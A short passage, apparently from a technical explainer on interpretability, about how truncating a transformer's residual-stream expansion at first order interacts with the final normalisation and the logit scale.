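Amplification also complicates the illustration. In the aligned case, the 80 layers only lengthen the embedding, from 1 to about 2,048. Truncation at order one leaves a vector of length 9 that points in the same direction. If the final normalisation is recomputed, the predictions don't change, even though more than 99% of the stream's length came from higher orders. If the recorded scale factor is used instead, every logit is about 228 times too small.
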